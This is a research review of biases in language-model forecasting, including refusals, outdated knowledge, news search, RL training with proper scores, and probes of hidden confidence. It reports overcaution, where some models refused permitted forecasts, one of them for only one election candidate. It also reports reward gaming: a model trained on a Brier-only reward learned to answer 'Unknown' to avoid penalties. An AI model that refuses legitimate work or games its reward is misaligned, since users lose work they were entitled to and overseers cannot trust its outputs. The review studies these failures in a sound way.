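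Politeness might also explain some of the models' failures to predict personal attacks. Predicting that a discussion will end in an attack means predicting that one of the people in it will behave badly. Predicting rising deaths in a war doesn't require accusing anyone in particular, and there the models predicted too much harm. But GPT-4o predicted too many attacks in Wikipedia discussions, which doesn't fit this explanation unless the labelled examples overcame its politeness.

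Forecasts of other events could distinguish politeness from a reluctance to predict harm. A flood is harmful, but forecasting one insults nobody, so a model with a general reluctance to predict harm should give it too little probability. Forecasting that a singer will come last in a talent contest is unkind but involves no harm of the sort that refusal training covers, so a polite model should give that result too little probability.

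*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compared models with human raters at predicting the behaviour of people described in short scenarios, for use in digital health programmes. The models did about as well as the raters, but both sets of predictions differed from what real people did. The paper mentions that people tend to be too optimistic about their own future, which could affect models that learn from human writing, and leaves this for later research.

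### When a model declines to forecast

Some models refuse to give a forecast. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), researchers asked models to predict how favourably voters would view the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. Several models declined some of the questions, often citing the uncertainty of the future or the risk of influencing voters. Claude 3 Haiku refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. The researchers suspect that developers deliberately added safeguards against election misinformation, though these should have applied to both candidates.

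Refusals can make a model's forecasts look directionally biased, depending on how researchers score the refusals. Suppose a model forecasts 100 possible attacks, giving 80% to half of them and 20% to the other half. Both figures are exactly right, so 50 attacks happen. Now suppose the model refuses to answer 20 of the questions it would have given 80%.

| How the researcher treats the 20 refusals | Mean forecast | Share that happened | Signed error |
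|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves those questions out | 42.5% | 42.5% | 0 |
| Counts them as 50% | 44% | 50% | −6 points |
| Counts them as 0% | 34% | 50% | −16 points |

Leaving out the refused questions gives the right signed error here, but the remaining questions are no longer typical of the full set. If the model had refused only when it was about to make a bad forecast, leaving those questions out would make it look more accurate than it is. Researchers who want to know whether refusal training biases forecasts therefore need to report how often a model refused, and on which questions, separately from the forecasts it gave.

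## Outdated knowledge, news searches and errors shared between models

A model that neither hedges nor leans toward yes can still forecast badly because its information is out of date. Its training text ends at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, so it has no information about later events unless someone supplies it.

Suppose a model's training data ends when a share index is at 5,000. A year later the index is at 6,000, and a user asks whether it will be above 5,800 next month. The model might forecast 10% when the true chance is 80%. It would also give 90% to the opposite event, so checking that the two forecasts add up to 100% would not reveal the error. Over many such questions the signed error would be strongly negative, much as if the model had a status quo bias. But the model may estimate monthly price changes well, in which case giving it the current level would correct the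 error. If prices had fallen since the cutoff, its forecasts would be too high instead. Outdated knowledge therefore causes a directional bias only when the things the questions cover have moved mostly one way since the cutoff.

### Forecasting without a search

Forecasting prompts usually state today's date, but that may not be enough to stop a model from treating an older year as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models fragments such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether they continued with a past-tense verb. The 13 base models stopped preferring the past tense at a year that was, on average, ten months away from their pretraining cutoff. Stating a different year in the prompt changed a model's answer to a direct question about the current year 94.6% of the time, but moved the year implied by its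 verbs to the stated one only 1.7% of the time. These are tests of grammar on small open models, so they don't show that forecasts suffer in the same way.

Alur and colleagues measured how missing news affects forecasts. On each night from 15 to 21 August 2025, they drew 250 open prediction markets at random and ran the AIA Forecaster on them with and without search, giving it no market prices in either case. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On these, they report a Brier score of 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. The market prices scored 0.1111, but 64 questions are too few to distinguish this from the score with search.

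The forecasts without search scored worse than always saying 50%, which would have scored 0.25. This can happen without any directional bias. If half of all events happen and a forecaster's numbers are unrelated to the outcomes, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected Brier score is 0.25 + 0.2² = 0.29. A standard deviation of 33 points gives 0.36. If the system applied its usual stretch away from 50%, that made the score worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a slope of √3 can't raise a score of 0.25 above 0.34. Alur and colleagues don't report whether the forecasts without search were mostly too high or too low.

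A larger group of models did almost as badly. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models without search about 94 events that resolved after all the models' cutoffs. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313 and was no better than chance at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. Missing news may not be the only problem, because on a larger set of questions, the market price on the date of each model's cutoff was more accurate than that model. Some of those questions had already closed by then, which helped the market but may have helped the models too.

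On ForecastBench, search made far less difference to the AIA Forecaster:

| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Weaker search service, queries fixed in advance | 0.1217 |
| Weaker search service, model chooses follow-up queries | 0.1182 |
| Better search service, queries fixed in advance | 0.1174 |
| Better search service, model chooses follow-up queries | 0.1140 |

The age of the model's knowledge probably explains much of the contrast. o3's knowledge cutoff was 31 May 2024, less than two months before the ForecastBench forecast date but more than 14 months before the live test. The 64 markets also closed within days, so very recent news may have mattered more for them than for most questions.

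The table also helps explain why some earlier studies found no benefit from search. The weakest search method barely improved on no search. Earlier researchers also often put the market price in the prompt, and the price already summarises much of the news. On ForecastBench's prediction-market questions, the score was 0.116 with neither search nor the price. Adding only the price lowered it to 0.103, while adding only search lowered it to 0.085.

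### Accuracy over five years of news

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured the decline over a longer period. They used language models to write more than 31,000 questions from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024, then tested eight models on them. Over the period, average accuracy without search fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on four-option multiple-choice questions.

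Part of the fall in accuracy on true-or-false questions comes from refusals, which Dai and colleagues counted as wrong. Mixtral 8x7B increasingly declined to predict the future, and its yearly accuracy fell from 58% to 36%, well below chance. When Mixtral and the smaller Mistral 7B are excluded, the yearly average for the remaining models fell from 66.7% to 57.2%.

The evidence that ageing knowledge caused the rest is mixed. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% per year before its cutoff and 19% per year after it, but its accuracy on true-or-false questions fell faster before the cutoff than after. The decline also steepened for all the models around September 2021, although their known cutoffs ranged from that month to July 2024.

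Giving the models recent articles improved accuracy in many cases but didn't stop the decline. Most models declined even when they could read the article containing the answer, although their accuracy then approached 90%. Dai and colleagues infer that the models' internal representations of the world were out of date. Later questions may also have been harder or less clear, which would explain why models with different cutoffs declined together. The true-or-false questions were designed so that half the answers were yes and half were no, which would make the signed error easy to calculate, but the published figures show only accuracy.

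### When news makes forecasts worse

Search usually helps, but not on every kind of question. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, with and without search. Search improved every model's overall score but made seven of the ten worse on politics. GPT-5.2's Brier score on political markets was about equal to the market's without search and almost one and a half times the market's with it. Only 30 of the markets were political, and Lee and colleagues give no margins of error.

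*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) examines how news can mislead a model. Karkar and Chopra collected about 10,000 prediction-market questions from January to July 2025, filtered out trivial and personal ones, and sampled 25 in each of six categories. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered every question twice, once with only the question and its date, and once with up to ten news snippets from before that date. The table averages the four models' published accuracy.

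| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| All | 64% | 62% |

Overall, the news made almost no difference. Some of the changes within categories may be due to chance, since each is based on 25 questions. Karkar and Chopra also read the models' reasoning and described three recurring errors, with an example of each.

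They call the first error recency bias. One question, dated 11 June 2025, was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, the model had no current figure for the index and put the chance at 34%. When it was given snippets reporting that the index had returned to 6,000 and that strategists had raised their targets, its estimate rose to 54%. The index did not rise above 6,050. One outcome can't show that 54% was too high, but arithmetic suggests it was. The index had to rise by about 0.8% in two trading days. If daily changes have a standard deviation of 1%, the chance of that is about 29%. The news gave the model the right starting point, but the model overestimated the chance of a further rise.

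The second error is giving too much weight to rumours. When asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, the model raised its probability of yes from 12% to 42% after reading reports of tariffs as high as 145%. Tariffs did not pass 150%. Karkar and Chopra write that the news changed the model's answer to yes, but the response printed in their appendix is still no. The increase may also have been partly justified, because learning that tariffs are near 145% should make a forecaster think 150% more likely.

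The third error, definition drift, is the clearest mistake. The model was asked whether MATS applications would open in March. It first took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications that month, and forecast 58%. The search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, so the model switched to that meaning and lowered its forecast to 35%. Applications for the programme did open in March.

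News raised the forecast in two of these examples and lowered it in the third, and the paper doesn't report signed errors. Searching could plausibly make forecasts lean toward yes, since journalists write more often about tariffs that might rise than about tariffs that will probably stay the same. Lee and colleagues' data could be used to test this, because they include forecasts from the same models on the same markets with and without search.

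### Three models with similar errors

If models from different companies make the same errors, consulting several of them gives less protection against error than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models received each question and its background, but no news search. All three over-predicted events, with signed errors of +11.8 points for GPT-4o, +7.1 for Claude and +14.0 for Gemini. Hedging alone probably doesn't explain this, because fewer than half of the events the models put near 50% happened. Some outcomes were probably in the training data, which would have made the errors smaller.

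Spiro then calculated each model's error on each question as the forecast minus the outcome. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise".

A high correlation is almost inevitable with this method. The same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts, so when an event happens both errors are negative or zero, and when it doesn't both are positive or zero. If two sets of forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, and vary equally, the correlation between their errors is

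variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)

If outcomes are split evenly, their variance is 0.25. If two random number generators independently produce forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance of each set of forecasts is 0.04, and the correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. Random forecasts could therefore have more strongly correlated errors than GPT-4o and Claude do.

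Spiro compares a correlation of 0.77 between models with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but doesn't allow for the effect of a shared outcome. The comparison is fair only if a shared outcome affects the human figures to the same extent.

A better comparison is to subtract one model's error from another's, which removes the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. The published Brier scores, signed errors and correlations together imply a root-mean-square difference of 25 to 30 percentage points between two models' forecasts for the same question. On the same measure, two runs of GPT-5.1 in Yuan and colleagues' test would differ by about 14 points. The questions and prompts weren't the same, but 25 to 30 points is a lot of disagreement if the models are effectively a single oracle.

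The models seem to share some error beyond what unpredictable outcomes would explain. Metaculus's combined human forecast had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions. If all of that error came from unpredictable outcomes, and the models' own mistakes were independent, the models' errors would correlate at about 0.5, well below the observed 0.77. But the human forecasters could read the news and the models couldn't, so much of the extra correlation could come from the models lacking the same information.

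The correlation also doesn't measure a shared directional bias, because calculating it removes each model's average error. Two models' errors could correlate perfectly even if one model was ten points too high on average and the other ten points too low. All three signed errors are positive, which is the evidence for a shared bias.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' forecasts, rather than their errors, on 113 Metaculus questions, so the comparison didn't depend on how the questions resolved. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a version of GPT-OSS-120B fine-tuned for forecasting differed more from them. But Aitchison and colleagues gave the models fixed prompts containing evidence gathered in advance, which may have made them agree more. Well-informed forecasters should also agree on easy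 questions, even if they share no bias.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This measure works for multiple-choice questions but not for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that estimates of models' similarity depend heavily on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Jo and colleagues analysed 72 models' answers to more than 14,000 exam-style questions. Once they allowed for differences in question difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. This adjustment can also hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the method attributed the models' shared failures to hard questions, and the similarity disappeared.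 With just three models, it would be very difficult to tell a hard question from a shared bias.

### Whether people picked up the models' errors

Spiro also looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For 179 questions open before and after the release, Spiro compared the combined human forecast from before November with the one from February 2023 or later. The forecasts had moved slightly toward what the language models later predicted, with a correlation of 0.20. Some of this correlation would appear even if the models had no influence, because the movement and the distance to the model's forecast are both measured from the same starting forecast, so random error in it makes the two correlate.

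This time Spiro adjusted for the outcome, since people and models can both move toward the truth independently. After that adjustment, human forecasts moved about 2% of the way toward the models' forecasts (estimated influence 0.023, 95% interval −0.027 to 0.073). The result is compatible with no influence or a modest one. Spiro calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

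In the last test, Spiro sorted questions into five categories, including technology and health, and compared the average human and model errors in each. The correlation across categories was 0.87 for questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 for later ones. Spiro concludes that the models had inherited human biases from their training text and had not passed new ones to people.

Five categories are too few to support that. Without technology, which had only 16 questions in the earlier period, the correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.55. People and models are also judged against the same outcomes, so if unusually few technology events happened by chance, both would appear too hopeful about technology. The published table gives a single model error per category, covering both periods, and about three quarters of the questions are from the earlier one. The models' figures therefore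 share more outcomes with the earlier human figures, so the correlation could fall after 2022 even if nobody's biases had changed.

### Pretraining text as the common source

We would expect the models to share a lean toward yes if they had learned it from similar text. But Spiro's three models also had the same prompt and lacked recent news, and their developers use similar post-training. Spiro mentions training data, human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes and leaves separating them to later work.

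The text explanation has two versions, which predict different errors. The first is that human writing is positive in tone because people write more readily about success than failure. A model that absorbed this tone should be optimistic. The second is about which events get written about. Dai and colleagues warn that questions written from news cover only events that definitely occurred. If training text has the same gap, almost every event the model read about would have happened, which could lead to acquiescence.

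Spiro's results fit the second version at least as well as the first, because the positive errors come from questions nobody sorted into good and bad. The models' predictions of far too many escalations of war are also evidence against a general optimism learned from text. Neither version is established. A positive tone in the text doesn't have to distort probabilities, since people may write more about weddings than divorces while the text still contains accurate divorce rates.

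OptimismBench doesn't answer the question either, because its scores don't measure positive tone. But some of the base models it tested lean toward yes and others toward no, so pretraining doesn't bias every model toward yes on that test.

Van Adrichem and colleagues' work on dates suggests how to test the idea properly. They studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers trained it on one body of text and then another, and counted how often each year appeared with past-tense and present-tense verbs in that pretraining data. The year implied by the text moved later between the two stages, and so did the year implied by the model's own verbs. Researchers could likewise count how often each body of text reports that similar ventures succeeded or failed, then ask the model about resolved events after each stage. If the tone of the text causes optimism, the gap between the model's forecasts for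 good and bad outcomes should widen when the text becomes more positive, before any post-training.

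## Training models on questions that have been resolved

If post-training can give a model a directional bias, more post-training should be able to remove it. The obvious method is to train the model on resolved questions, using a proper scoring rule as the reward. The average reward is highest when the forecast equals the event's true probability, so the reward works against a bias regardless of which stage of training caused it.

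The reward for removing a bias is small, though. With the Brier score, a forecast that is ten percentage points too high worsens the score by only 0.1² = 0.01 per question on average. Suppose a model gives 40% to events with a true chance of 30%. When such an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 30% would have scored better by 0.07. When it does happen, the 40% forecast scores better by 0.13. Since the events don't happen 70% of the time, the 30% forecast is better by an average of 0.01.

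For a ten-point lean, that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09 across questions, so it takes roughly 340 independent questions for the average to be two standard errors above zero. A five-point lean takes about 1,300 questions, and a two-point lean about 8,400. Measuring the signed error directly takes fewer questions, about 80 for a ten-point lean.

### The training loop

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this method to turn the open model Qwen3-32B into a forecaster called Foresight-32B. An automated pipeline took news articles published up to a chosen date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used later news to settle the outcomes, and the researchers discarded any question it couldn't settle with high confidence. This left 5,120 training questions, all about events after Qwen3's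 knowledge cutoff, so the model could not have memorized the answers.

Qwen3-32B received each question with only information from before the chosen date. It made four separate attempts, each with reasoning followed by a probability. The training program scored each probability against the outcome and subtracted the average of the four scores. It then adjusted the model to make the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

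The table shows how this works for an event with a 30% chance, with the Brier score as the reward. (Foresight-32B's reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is also a proper score.) An attempt's advantage is how much better it scored than the average of the four attempts.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage | Average after dividing by the spread |
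|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.2275 | +0.1225 | +0.0175 | +0.32 |
| 30% | −0.0775 | +0.0725 | +0.0275 | +0.29 |
| 40% | +0.0525 | +0.0025 | +0.0175 | +0.10 |
| 60% | +0.2525 | −0.1975 | −0.0625 | −0.71 |

On average, 30% has the largest advantage, as it should. But if this event happens, training favours 60%, the worst of the four forecasts, and the reasoning that led to it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a reward based on a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise what happened.

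### A training rule that pushes forecasts to the extremes

The last column of the table uses GRPO, the standard version of this method, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the four scores. A forecast of 20% then does better than one of 30%. The scores are more spread out when the event happens than when it doesn't (a standard deviation of 0.18 against 0.12), so the division gives less weight to the rarer outcome.

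In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived the target of such training, which in this example is 23% instead of 30%. When the attempts are close together, the target's log-odds are roughly the correct log-odds plus the log-odds of the model's current average forecast. Training moves a model that already forecasts 30% toward 16%, and once the model gets there, the target has fallen to 7%. Forecasts for events likelier than 50% move toward 100% in the same way. When most questions resolve no, more forecasts fall than rise, so this can look like a bias toward no.

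Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on Polymarket questions. After standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison on the open model GLM-4.5-Air, using two different proper scores as the reward. With both scores, the division made the probabilities worse, but the model's most likely answer was right about as often.

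Repeating questions during training can also push forecasts toward 0% or 100%. A model that sees a question again may have already learned the outcome, and it then scores better by being certain. Turtel and colleagues therefore showed their model each question only once. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests stopping training early for the same reason.

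### Better scores, but few signed errors

Training without the division has improved forecasts in several experiments. The third row comes from Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a worked example for users of the company's training service.

| Model | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
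| 14-billion-parameter model | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.192 | 0.089 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 256 from prediction markets | 0.200 | 0.171 | – | – |

Foresight-32B also beat Qwen3-235B, which has seven times as many parameters and scored 0.211 without forecasting training. The median of seven forecasts from Qwen3-32B, also without that training, scored 0.239, so little of Foresight-32B's gain comes from reducing random variation.

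None of these scores shows that training removed a directional bias. The published results for Foresight-32B include neither signed errors nor a calibration curve, but the calibration error limits how large the bias could be. It counts the gap in every bin as positive, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and the average signed error can't be larger. Foresight-32B's bias on the Metaculus questions was therefore at most 21.8 points in either direction before training and at most 10.4 after. Training may have removed a large bias, or there may never have been one. Turtel and colleagues have enough data to check, with 293 questions.

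It is also unclear how much of the improvement required training. Platt scaling would adjust the untrained model's forecasts by fitting only a slope and an intercept, but *Future-as-Label* doesn't include it among the baselines. The survey calls for a comparison of the two methods using the same data, model and computing budget.

Scores can also change a lot during training. In the Thinking Machines example, Qwen3.8-27B's Brier score on the same validation questions was 0.180 after 80 steps, 0.193 after 96 and 0.171 after 112. These changes are bigger than the 0.01 that a ten-point lean would add, so the lean could have appeared or disappeared without anyone noticing it in the score.

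The forecasting startup Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the model's score on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models in the comparison. On this scale, always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Mantic gives no calibration data, but it reports that a constant forecast of 18.8% would have scored 22.3, which implies that about 23% of the test events happened. If every event had a 23% chance, forecasts ten percentage points too high would lower the score by 3.5 points, so removing a bias of that size could account for about half of the gain.

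OpenForecaster is a version of Qwen3-8B trained mainly on 52,000 open-ended questions from the news, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. The model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* compares three rewards for training it. Rewarding only accuracy led to poor calibration. With only a Brier reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases, which let it avoid a penalty. Adding the two rewards cut these answers to about 4% and gave the best results.

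The combined reward also improved the calibration of the model's confidence in its own answers, but this does not guarantee better yes-or-no forecasts. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve the model's results on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final training set also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions. When Ye and colleagues applied the method to GLM-4.5-Air, the Brier score improved on one benchmark and worsened on another, possibly because the trained model searched for less news. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the OpenForecaster paper, reports that training on the unfiltered questions, many of which revealed the answer, made performance worse.

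### Questions that mostly resolve no

Training with a proper score teaches a model the base rate of its training questions, which helps as long as later questions resemble them. Suppose 20% of the training questions resolved yes, but 40% of a user's questions will, with equally strong evidence in both sets. A model that keeps the old base rate will give log-odds about one too low, so it will forecast 27% when the right answer is 50%. Its forecasts will be strongly biased toward no on the user's questions, even though they were unbiased on the training questions.

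*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports before-and-after figures that show the direction of bias, which is rare, though it covers a different kind of forecast, a small agent's estimates of its own chance of success as it worked through tasks. Before training, the agent's confidence averaged 47.5% and its success rate was 5.7%, a signed error of about +42 points. Training with four variants of a Brier-based reward lowered average confidence to between 8% and 16%, and the error fell to between +3 and +11 points.

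This is good evidence that training on outcomes can remove most of a very large bias. But always forecasting 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. The paper acknowledges that much of what the agent learned was how rarely it succeeds. The agent also became somewhat better at telling successes from failures. On easier tasks, the same low confidence could bias its forecasts in the other direction.

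A model trained on many questions that resolved no could also learn the wrong lesson. It might learn that the events in such questions seldom happen, or just that low probabilities score well. Both habits lead to the same forecasts until someone rewords a question so that yes means the event doesn't happen. The two would probably be especially hard to tell apart on Mantic's questions, because yes always means that something happens before a deadline.

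Training on every question in both its original and negated form should help reduce directional bias. Exactly half of the answers would then be yes, so giving low probabilities across the board would not improve a model's score, but knowing the base rate of an event still would.

The Thinking Machines data contain separate yes-or-no questions about each event, such as whether Paris Saint-Germain will win a match, whether Real Madrid will win and whether it will be a tie. Exactly one of the three must resolve yes, so a model's forecasts should add up to 100%. If they add up to 130%, they are ten points too high on average. Comparing these totals before and after training would be another way to check whether it had removed a lean or created one.

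### Belief and stated probability

A forecast can be wrong because the model found poor evidence or because it turned good evidence into the wrong probability. To separate these causes, Ye and colleagues saved the articles GLM-4.5-Air found before training and those it found after, then gave each set to both versions of the model. Their Brier score sums the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so its values are higher than those in the rest of this report.

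| Version making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06. Even without articles, the trained model did better than the untrained one by 0.035. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible outcomes scores 0.771 on this benchmark. Without articles, the untrained model did worse than that and the trained model did about the same, so much of the gain may come from learning not to make confident forecasts without evidence.

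The untrained model might have had a better estimate internally than the one it wrote down. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for such an estimate in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast. Like OpenForecaster, it answers open-ended questions and states its confidence. Each of its 36 layers represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. The researchers condensed the activations from one middle layer into a fixed-size summary, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from it whether the model's answer would be right. They did not change the forecasting model itself.

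They repeated this with two general models. The table also gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Correct answer ranked higher, stated | Correct answer ranked higher, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 76% | 76% |
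| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 67% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 69% | 78% |

Eternis-Forecaster was overconfident mainly when its stated confidence was high. It was right 70% of the time when it stated 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. In a separate run on almost the same questions, its confidence averaged about 50% and its accuracy about 37%. Training a model to forecast evidently doesn't always eliminate overconfidence.

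The figures for Eternis-Forecaster don't establish Sarfati and colleagues' conclusion that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The probe was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, so it could learn how often this model is right, but nobody had corrected the model's stated confidence in the same way. The stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe does. A simple rule that lowers 93% to 70% and 75% to 44% would remove much of the error without access to the model's internals.

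A fair test compares the probe with stated confidence corrected using the same data, but the paper does this only for mathematics problems. On those problems, for a version of Qwen3-8B trained to give calibrated confidence, the corrected confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

GLM-4.5-Air provides stronger evidence for a gap between what a model represents and what it writes. Its probe ranked answers better than its stated confidence did, and adjusting the stated numbers without changing their order could not close that gap. The advantage remained after the researchers removed cases where the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage after a similar check could have been due to chance. Even if a probe does have an advantage, the information it finds in the activations need not be a belief. For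 example, the probe might have learned to recognize questions that ask for the name of a stadium, and that the model usually gets those right.

These probes also can't show a lean toward yes, because they predict whether an open-ended answer is correct. To study that lean, researchers could ask yes-or-no questions in both wordings, then fit a probe and a correction of the stated forecasts to the same outcomes. If the probe's forecasts were more accurate than the corrected ones, the model would hold useful information that its stated probabilities leave out.

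### What prompts can do

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than training, but it has done little to improve accuracy. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a plain prompt on 100 ForecastBench questions with GPT-4o, two Claude 3.5 models and Llama 3.1 405B. In their main analysis, none improved the Brier score significantly. Two made it worse by about 0.03, including an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning.

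A simpler analysis, which ignored that many forecasts were about the same question, found that three prompts produced significant gains of 0.015 to 0.019. Two of them asked about base rates or how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases. The third told the model to step back and think about the broader problem. In a second experiment, the researchers combined the promising prompts, added some from companies and earlier papers, and included OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, but again found no significant improvement.

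One possible reason is that models settle on much of a forecast before they start to reason. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger Eternis model answer without reasoning. Its confidence on each question was nearly the same as when it reasoned first, and it gave the same answer on 67% of questions.

Prompts did change the forecasts, though. Forecasts were on average 13 points from 50% with the plain prompt and 20 points with the Bayesian one, so a prompt can reduce apparent hedging and still make accuracy worse. The mean forecast was 45.3% with the plain prompt and 42.7% with the prompt about 100 similar cases. If the plain forecasts were ten points too high, lowering them all by 2.6 points would improve the Brier score by only about 0.005, so a smaller upward bias is unlikely to explain most of that prompt's apparent gain.

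The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful correction. Completely removing a ten-point lean would improve the Brier score by only 0.01, which might not have been statistically significant because the standard error for each prompt's effect was about 0.0055. Signed errors would be a better test, but the paper gives the mean forecast for each prompt without the share of events that happened.
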